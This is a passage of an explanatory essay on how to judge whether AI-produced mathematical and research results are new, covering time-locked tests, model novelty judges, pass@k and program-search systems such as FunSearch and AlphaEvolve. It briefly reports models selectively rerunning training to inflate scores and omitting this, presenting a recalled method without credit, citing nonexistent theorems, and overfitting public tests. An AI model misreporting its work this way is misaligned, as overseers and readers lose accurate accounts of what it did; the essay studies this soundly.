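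Problem 397 is harder to judge. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and so did GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle. Both solutions looked new until someone recognised the problem as a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems circulate widely online with their solutions, so a model could well have trained on this one. But the counterexample is elementary enough that a capable model could also find it without having seen the solution.

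For problem 935, there is good evidence against copying. Van Doorn posted his construction after the knowledge cutoff of Aletheia's underlying model, and the logs show that the system didn't open the page while working on the problem. People therefore already knew the solution, but it wasn't in the training data, at least not from this source. The team needed both the logs and the cutoff date to show this, because the logs alone could rule out only that the system looked up the answer during the run, not that the model had learned it in training.

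### What an unsuccessful search is worth

No search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist, partly because the solution may follow from a more general theorem that never mentions the problem. Feng and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound on novelty. They also think it plausible that people found all the remaining AI solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

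An unsuccessful search is still evidence, and its strength depends on two things. If q is the chance beforehand that an earlier solution exists, and s is the chance that a search would find it, then after an unsuccessful search the chance that one exists is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}.$$

Suppose a search finds existing solutions 80% of the time. For an obscure problem of the kind Aletheia could solve, the probability q that a solution already exists might be about 0.7 before the search, since nine of the 13 had known solutions. After an unsuccessful search, there would still be a 32% chance that one exists. For a famous conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades, q might be 0.02, and the chance after an unsuccessful search would be only 0.4%. A second search lowers these figures further, but by less if it uses the same databases and search terms.

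Much of the evidence that a solution is new therefore comes from the problem's fame. When an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, hardly anyone needed to ask whether a forgotten paper had already done so. Adamczewski and Bloom used this advantage to design a test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom selected 68 problems for their interest and difficulty. All were still open in August 2026, and most had attracted mathematicians' attention for decades.

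This largely rules out a forgotten solution, but not the use of a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. A small change to an existing method that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

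Rediscovery is much more likely with less famous questions, as a project in functional analysis shows. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used a program to collect open questions from published papers and had a model work on them. They list 126 full solutions, 140 questions that the literature already answered, and 116 whose answers it implied. The 116 are the most worrying for anyone claiming novelty, because there may be no paper that states the answer in a form a search would match. The researchers call their claims of novelty provisional until specialists have examined the literature more thoroughly.

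### Research ideas

A proposed research idea is harder to check than a theorem because it has no exact statement to look up, so researchers often ask experts how novel it seems. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. When researchers carried out the ideas in a 2025 follow-up, the scores of the model's ideas fell further than the scores of the human ideas. A proposal can seem novel partly because it leaves out details that would expose its weaknesses or its similarity to earlier work.

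In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues point out that the ratings from the 2024 study cover one idea generator and seven topics, and that students supplied most of the ratings. Readers can also compare an idea only with work they remember. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead asked annotators to trace generated research documents back to earlier work. They found proposals that copied an existing method but described it in new words. Readers' impressions and counts of shared n-grams would not reliably catch this, so having annotators look for a specific source is a stricter test than having reviewers give a score.

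### Models as judges of novelty

Expert time is expensive, so developers of systems that generate research ideas often have another language model judge how novel the ideas are. Some systems also use these verdicts to decide which ideas to keep. Sternlicht and colleagues used papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, to test whether such verdicts are reliable.

The researchers began with two groups of papers at opposite extremes of novelty. The novel group consisted of accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel group met the opposite conditions. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas in a single attempt, without access to the literature, and assumed that each idea was less novel than the top paper it was paired with. To check this, a computer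 science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects. In one version, the prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When the researchers removed this statement and only asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties count as errors in the accuracy figure, so part of the drop may come from the model no longer choosing between the ideas. But the shift doesn't depend on whether the researchers labelled the ideas correctly, because the pairs were the same both times.

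The same prompt change affected different models differently, and a judge that was stable on human papers could be unstable on generated ideas. This makes comparisons between idea generators unreliable. When the researchers compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate changed by up to 29 percentage points.

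Giving the judge related papers helped only some models. In one case, a judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after receiving papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known parts, but called it novel when the papers it received didn't contain the same combination. Both errors come from treating a few search results as conclusive.

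More elaborate judges didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tested two programs built to assess novelty, both of which search the literature before judging it. A single prompt to the same underlying model did better than both, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost.

### When a correct judgment doesn't reach the reader

A model can also recognise that a question is open and still give an answer that suggests otherwise. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he excluded them from the search results. Each model first answered an ordinary request to check whether anyone had studied the question. Then, in a new session with the same retrieved papers, it had to answer yes or no. Two other models judged whether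 each answer to the ordinary request clearly presented the question as open.

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having done most of it. All six systems had a gap of at least 30 points:

| Model | Judged unstudied | Ordinary answer clearly open |
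|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

Hedging can be right, because an open question may be only a small step beyond existing work, but the models often understated the size of that step. On these questions, their answers described 43 cited papers as answering the research question or differing from it in only one core part. An independent check by a model found 34 of these descriptions wrong. The systems that had written the answers rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions when they checked the papers separately.

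The closest earlier paper seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind made open questions by changing parts of questions that published papers had answered, then gave the models the original paper and three others on the same topic. When he replaced the original with another paper on the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers.

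His remedy is a template that builds the answer from the separate judgment. It states that judgment first, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered. This raised the share of Astra's answers that clearly presented the question as open from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to state their judgment first helped much less, raising the share across all six systems from 52% to 63% when they all received the same papers. But the template makes the answer match the judgment almost by design, so any error in the judgment carries over into the answer. Results were mixed when other models played researchers reading the corrected answers.

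A model's judgment of whether a question has been studied is much less reliable when it can neither look up nor recall the relevant paper. Zyskind tested Astra on questions that published papers had answered, withholding the answering paper each time. Astra recognised that the question had been studied in 92% of cases when it could recall the paper from training, but in only 21% when it couldn't, although there were just 14 questions of the second kind. A forgotten remark from 1981 or a theorem printed only in an old textbook presents the same difficulty, so a model's confident "not studied" is weak evidence in the cases where rediscovery is most likely.

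Models are worse at telling studied questions from open ones when asked for a novelty score than when asked, yes or no, whether someone has studied the question. Zyskind compared the two approaches on 40 studied questions and 40 open versions of them, measuring how often each approach ranked a random studied question as less new than a random open one. The models' estimates of whether someone had studied the question gave the correct ranking 84% of the time. Their novelty scores did so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

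Older test sets have the opposite problem, because models may already know the papers whose novelty they are judging. When current models assessed ideas submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, they classified as already studied 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, compared with 28% of those rated least novel. The models also recognised the papers rated most novel more often than the others.

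### What a sound check must include

A claim that a solution was already known is much easier to check than a claim that it is new, because anyone with the right knowledge can read the earlier paper. Models are therefore more useful for finding possible earlier solutions than for declaring a result new. In a sound check, they would search for restatements, special cases and more general theorems, as well as the original wording. Specialists would then read the closest matches and look in places that the models can't search. Feng and colleagues found that this step took longer and was harder than checking the proofs.

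Formal verification can't replace a literature search. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a stated theorem, but not that the statement is the one Erdős intended or that nobody had proved it before. The search must therefore establish what the problem originally asked as well as whether anyone had solved it. It should also assess the result, the proof and the method separately, since any of them can be new when the others are not.

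*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) proposes making checks for novelty part of how mathematicians publish AI results. Developers would release the generated solutions, and groups of mathematicians would openly work through them, establish which ideas are new, and credit the earlier work that the model left out before others build on the results. This would give people like van Doorn time to recognise their own work before a claim of novelty spreads.

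Finally, whoever announces the result should publish the full record of the model's work, as Mossel also asks, along with the model's cutoff date and the sources it opened. Outsiders can then sometimes rule out copying even when an earlier solution turns up, as they could for problem 935. If they can't rule it out, the claim that the model found the solution itself remains unproven, even if the solution is correct and no earlier one is known.

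## Can models reach discoveries made after their training data ended?

For problem 935, a cutoff date and a log of opened pages were enough to show that the model hadn't copied van Doorn's construction. Researchers can create the same situation on purpose with a time-locked test. They take a model with a known training cutoff, give it a question that someone answered only after that date, block its access to the answer, and check what it produces.

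A time-locked test separates discovery from retrieval better than a similarity score does. A similarity score requires the training data and is a poor measure of novelty for proofs. A time-locked test mainly requires the date the training data ended and the date the solution was published, so outsiders can run it on commercial models. It rules out every way of copying the later solution, including paraphrase and translation. Researchers also know that the problem has a solution, which they don't know with an open problem.

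Even when a discovery was made after a model's training data ended, the data may include an equivalent result published decades earlier, or recent papers that already contain most of the steps leading to it. A success is also a rediscovery of something people already know, so it can only show that the model's result was new relative to its training data.

### Problems that someone solved in 2026

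Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) applied this design to research mathematics in *OpenFrontiers*. They collected 110 publicly posed problems that were open at the start of 2026 and were resolved between January and September, and added 90 that remained open. They confirmed the solutions to 85 of the resolved problems by compiling a Lean proof or recomputing an explicit object such as a counterexample.

Each problem is a statement in Lean. On a yes-or-no question, a model must give the answer and prove it, since a guess would be right half the time. Two independent Lean checkers have to accept the proof. The team also replaced the problems' names with neutral labels and rewrote comments that hinted at the answers.

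They tested seven agents, which are language models that can run programs and compile Lean, on a subset of 40 resolved and 10 open problems. An agent had three hours and five processor cores for each problem, under three conditions:

- Closed-book: no outside documents.
- Frozen retrieval: preprints, Wikipedia and mathematics forums as they stood before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution in the subset.
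- Live web: the whole internet, with a log of every address.

The team ran everything twice. In the first set of runs, an attempt ended when the agent stopped working. In the second, the software restarted the agent each time and told it how much time was left. The numbers of resolved problems solved, out of 40, were:

| Agent | Closed-book, free to stop | Closed-book, restarted | Frozen retrieval, restarted | Live web, restarted |
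|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The live-web scores mostly measure retrieval. In 167 of the 181 live-web successes across both sets of runs, the agents had opened a page containing a solution. On Erdős problem 152, a typical case, the agents failed all 28 attempts without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a finished Lean proof. GPT-6.1-sol's live-web success rate of two thirds therefore overstates the share of recent research problems it can solve without finding an existing solution.

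Access to older literature didn't help. Over both sets of runs, the agents succeeded 28 times closed-book and 25 times with access to it. These 53 successes involved eight different problems, and 44 of them came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. The agents solved one of the 21 problems that the team rated most important, in a single run. It was a conjecture in group theory that a finite example settles.

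### Why the agents gave up

When they were free to stop, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically used between 20 seconds and four minutes of their three hours. Claude left a Lean file in only 3 of its 50 closed-book attempts. Restarting GPT-6.1-sol kept it working to the time limit in most attempts and raised its score from 2 to 7. Claude's score rose too, but 41 of its 50 closed-book attempts ended because it tried nothing further and kept replying that no progress was possible.

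Yao and colleagues didn't test why this happens. One plausible reason is that the models recognised many of the problems. A model whose training data describes a conjecture as open for fifty years may reasonably predict that three hours won't be enough to solve it, and so try less. If so, the lower scores partly reflect how readily a model attempts a problem, which developers can change with a prompt or a better scaffold.

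### When a model's own family found the answer

For 55 of the 110 resolved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models account for 46 of these. A publication date after a model's training cutoff therefore isn't enough to show that the solution was absent from its training data. The stated cutoff usually describes text collected from the web, but a developer could also train a new model on an internal model's output, including solutions the developer hasn't published yet.

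Yao and colleagues therefore calculated a second score for each agent. It leaves out problems whose solution came from the same developer's models, as well as those solved before the agent's cutoff. This left 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models and 30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 remaining problems and only 3 of the 25 excluded ones, so there is no sign that it had absorbed its family's solutions. (The excluded problems may simply be harder.)

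The exclusion is needed to rule out recall, but it also removes the problems where a developer's models have already made discoveries. People or other companies solved the remaining problems first, so the second score probably understates what the developer's best systems can do. Clean test problems are also becoming scarcer. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 problems resolved from January to June and for 41 of the 76 resolved from July to September.

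### Inventing a training method

A time-locked test can also use an invention as its target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) published after the models' training data ended.

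When a program fails its tests, it often produces an error message, which ordinary reward training ignores. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses these messages. It gives the model its attempt again along with the error message, then shifts the model's original predictions towards those it makes after seeing the message.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 GPU-hours each, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods in Sol's training data. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

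Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

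By the time the evaluation was finished, newer models had come out that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it presented without naming the source. Only the transcript, in which Astra searched the code for "SDPO", makes it clear that the score reflects memory. In a time-locked test, the same score would have been the best evidence of invention.

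These later runs also make the 15% figure harder to interpret. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the published result, even with knowledge of the method, and Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Part of the gap therefore comes from difficulty implementing an idea rather than coming up with one. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it is one published success from a field in which many groups try many ideas. A typical human project might also achieve only a fraction of its gain.

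### Questions whose answers were still private

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on unpublished research instead of relying on training cutoff dates. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Since the answers weren't online, the agents could use the open web.

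Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as if they were conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, but 2 and 1 for quality. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong later, when they dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial data sets. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

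The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and used less than half of their budget for model use. But they ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors.

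Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents tended to withdraw attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. Epoch AI's results were sharply different, perhaps because its models had a specific number to raise.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so these weren't specific to one model. Still, the results date from mid-2026, and the developers have since replaced the models tested.

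### Models trained only on old text

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious time-locked test, which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. The test would bear directly on Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the leap to new premises, although data up to 1911 would already contain some of general relativity's premises. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

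No published experiment appears to have shown a model reaching either theory of relativity from text that predates it. Several suitable models exist. The developer Hla trained *GPT-1905*, which has 3.3 billion parameters, on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They cite Hassabis's question and suggest testing such models on later inventions as future research.

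The closest thing to a result is Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model trained with rewards to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Its model card reports a score of 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation. The task is much easier than Einstein's, because someone who knows the later discoveries has picked out the observations that matter. If the judge's rewards draw on modern physics, training can also pass some of that knowledge to the model.

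Old text is also hard to keep free of later material, since scanned books can have wrong dates or modern introductions. According to the card for another of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens, includes some data from after 1900. The model that scored 0.58 appears to have started from that base.

Even a historically clean model's failure would be hard to interpret. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a sixteenth of the largest public corpus that Saakyan and colleagues searched, and GPT-1905 was trained on about 1% as much text as that corpus. Models this small can't do the research mathematics that current models can, whatever period their text comes from. Hassabis's test needs a model that is both historically clean and about as capable as today's best, and there may not be enough surviving text from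 before 1911 to train one in the usual way.

### Why low scores and famous successes coexist

Yao and colleagues' agents solved at most seven of 40 resolved problems closed-book, but AI systems had already supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40. So the low scores can't mean that such problems are beyond AI. Those earlier systems may have been stronger, had more time, or made many more attempts. The Erdős test by Adamczewski and Bloom gives some idea of how much each of these matters.

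Five models each attempted 68 open problems once, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All had the same budget, so the difference came from the model. Yao and colleagues tested neither Astra nor any Fable model.

The time allowed also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five of the 68 problems. Its 14 solutions to these five each took at least five hours, so none would have fitted into the three hours that Yao and colleagues allowed. One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Astra's cheapest solution to this problem took 27 hours and cost $405, which was over the limit, so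 it didn't count towards the official score.

The number of problems tried also affects how announced successes should be interpreted. At a success rate of 3%, a developer that tries 1,000 hard problems can expect about 30 solutions, and if it announces only those, the public sees 30 successes and no failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Large releases, such as the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026, should likewise be judged against the number of problems the models attempted.

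Even a low success rate can be valuable. Two solutions from 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a leading journal. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, also found low success rates but some valuable results on a different set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Most of the leading models scored under 10%, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each settled an open question or improved on the best published result in three cases.

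Success rates also varied widely between problems. Astra solved one of the 68 Erdős problems in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 others produced no solutions. On three more problems, it succeeded in one of three attempts or two of four. An average success rate of 3% is therefore a poor guide to a model's chance of solving a particular problem, which may be close to 100% or close to zero.

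## How much is owed to making many attempts and keeping the best?

A model that nearly always fails at a problem may still solve it if someone pays for enough attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Someone who makes many attempts can publish the one that worked. How much others should trust it depends mostly on how that person chose it.

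### Estimating success over many attempts

Researchers summarise such results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They could draw k answers and note whether any was right, but that would give them a single yes or no. They get a steadier estimate by drawing a larger number of answers, n, counting the correct ones, c, and calculating how often a random group of k would include at least one of them:

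$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, that share for groups of ten is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average. Putting the observed 2% directly into the first formula gives 0.18, and this shortcut underestimates pass@10 on average.

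An average success rate is of little use for predicting what more attempts would achieve, because success rates can differ widely between problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a set of ten problems. If it has a 10% chance on each problem, ten attempts per problem should solve about 65% of them. If it always solves one problem and never solves the others, ten attempts per problem will still solve only that one.

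A high pass@k is also useless to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports sampling 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many problems, correct answers were rare, so choosing the most common answer would miss them. That method is roughly what let the chess models outplay the people in their data, but it can only find the answers a model already produces most often. If the model seldom produces a new solution, another method has to identify it.

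### When the verifier is reliable

If a proof checker selects the proof, the number of failed attempts affects only what the proof cost and how often to expect another, not whether the chosen proof is correct. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a solution takes 1,000 attempts on average, or $1,000 at a dollar per attempt.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on 353 Erdős problems that had been stated in Lean. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

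Its failed attempts show why the checker mattered. In some, the system moved the whole difficulty into an unproved helper statement that slightly reworded the problem. In others, it relied on nonexistent theorems that it described as established. A tired reader might accept either, but neither counts as a finished proof in Lean because a step is missing. People still had to check the formal statements. On two of the nine problems, the system first proved a version with a different notion of density, then solved the intended version after people corrected the statement.

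The solved problems cost a few hundred dollars each, but Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that this excludes the cost of the search on the rest of the 353 problems. If the search had cost $300 per problem across the whole set, each of the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000. The true figure may be higher, because the search on each unsolved problem ran to the limit of 3,000 working sessions.

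### When the judge makes mistakes

A proof checker can't verify most candidate solutions. Suppose instead that a judge gives each candidate a score equal to its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 points above it.

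Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality is about 2.3. Selection did find a candidate far above average, but its score is twice its true quality. The gap between score and quality also grows with the number of candidates, from 1.1 with ten to 2.3 with a thousand.

Scoring the winner again with independent errors would give 2.3 on average, so a retest is an easy correction. It works only if the second set of errors is independent of the first, which isn't the case when, for example, the same judge overrates confident prose both times.

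When a judge only accepts or rejects, its errors limit how much more attempts can help. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct, every correct program passes the tests, and 1% of the faulty programs pass too. About half of the programs that pass will be faulty, however many the model writes. If 20% of its programs were correct, 96% of those that passed would be correct. Selection is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most want to use it.

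In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks. Each model wrote at least 50 programs per task. The researchers selected programs that passed the task's standard tests, then used a more thorough set of hidden tests to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

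The team also calculated how many attempts were worth making if accepting a faulty program carried a penalty. The best number was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even when attempts were free. Most of the gap between models came from tasks with poor tests. The models are old, but the ceiling applies to any model whose answers are selected using an imperfect test.

The same problem appears in newer search systems. Four such systems used public tests to select programs for programming-contest problems, and Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, rescored those programs on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same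 problem.

### How FunSearch builds on its own attempts

A search that keeps partial progress can do far better than independent attempts, which all start from scratch. Suppose a solution needs 15 improvements, each with a 1% chance per attempt. The probability of getting all 15 in one attempt is $10^{-30}$, so independent attempts would take about $10^{30}$ tries on average, far more than anyone could run. If a scoring program detects each improvement and the search keeps it, the search needs only 15 × 100 = 1,500 attempts on average.

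Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used this principle in FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in n dimensions, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). At the time, mathematicians knew the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

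FunSearch works as follows:

1. People write a scoring program and a skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model only has to write the function that sets the priorities. The starting version gives every point the same priority.
2. The software picks two earlier functions, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last. The model writes the next version.
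3. The software runs the new function. It throws out functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set, and scores the rest by the size of their cap sets.
4. The software stores the new function and returns to step 2. To keep the functions varied, it maintains several separate populations. Every four hours it empties the worst half of them and restarts each with a top function from one of the others.

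The starting function gives a cap set of 256 points in eight dimensions if ties go to the point that comes first in numerical order. This set consists of every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

Only four of 140 experiments found the 512-point set. Running ten of these experiments would have given a 26% chance of finding it, by the formula for pass@k. Success was more common on a related problem about admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. On that problem, 60% of the experiments found the full admissible set the team was looking for, and every experiment improved on the previous record.

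FunSearch's results depended on the language model as well as on the million or so samples. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classifies FunSearch as enumerative search, because it generates candidates by a general procedure and tests them. It also notes that Romera-Paredes and colleagues could not find the same admissible sets with a conventional logic solver or with an evolutionary search that made random changes. The model evidently produced much better variations than random changes did, although the team believes the model used little information about the problem itself.

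People also improved the search while it was under way. The first program for admissible sets raised the lower bound on the growth factor of cap sets per dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric sets. That raised the bound to 2.2202, more than four times the first gain. A later system, *X-evolve* (2025), reached 2.2203.

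Rerunning the cap set search with a current model would no longer test whether a model can discover the winning program. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out that any model trained since that program was published may have seen it.

### AlphaEvolve and its two levels of search

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same loop on larger programs. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones. The system runs new programs through increasingly difficult tests, so it spends little time on bad ones.

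On most of the mathematical problems, each program is a search routine that gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, rather than building the desired object directly. A single reply from the model can therefore set off millions of conventional trial-and-error steps, so the whole system tries far more candidates than the number of samples suggests.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a standard method from 1969 needs. AlphaEvolve produced the program behind its matrix results through 15 successive edits, so this process resembles the example in which a search keeps each improvement.

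*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) later reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including its failures. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that many cheap runs beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so extra attempts did not make up for the weaker model.

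Expert advice often made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and at first its sets were much larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve soon found much smaller sets and eventually matched the best known size up to minor terms.

Most of the work in such searches does not contribute to the final program. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each. On mathematical problems, the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines the search had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

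### Does elaborate search beat simple sampling?

If so much of the search is wasted, a simpler procedure might do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the same prompt and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model writes programs in batches, and each prompt for the next batch includes a few randomly chosen programs from the last batch that ran without errors. Neither method selects programs by score until the final choice.

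The team compared them with purpose-built systems in four areas, under similar limits on money, time or the number of programs tested.

| Task | Limit | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Equal or better on 4 | Equal or better on 6 |
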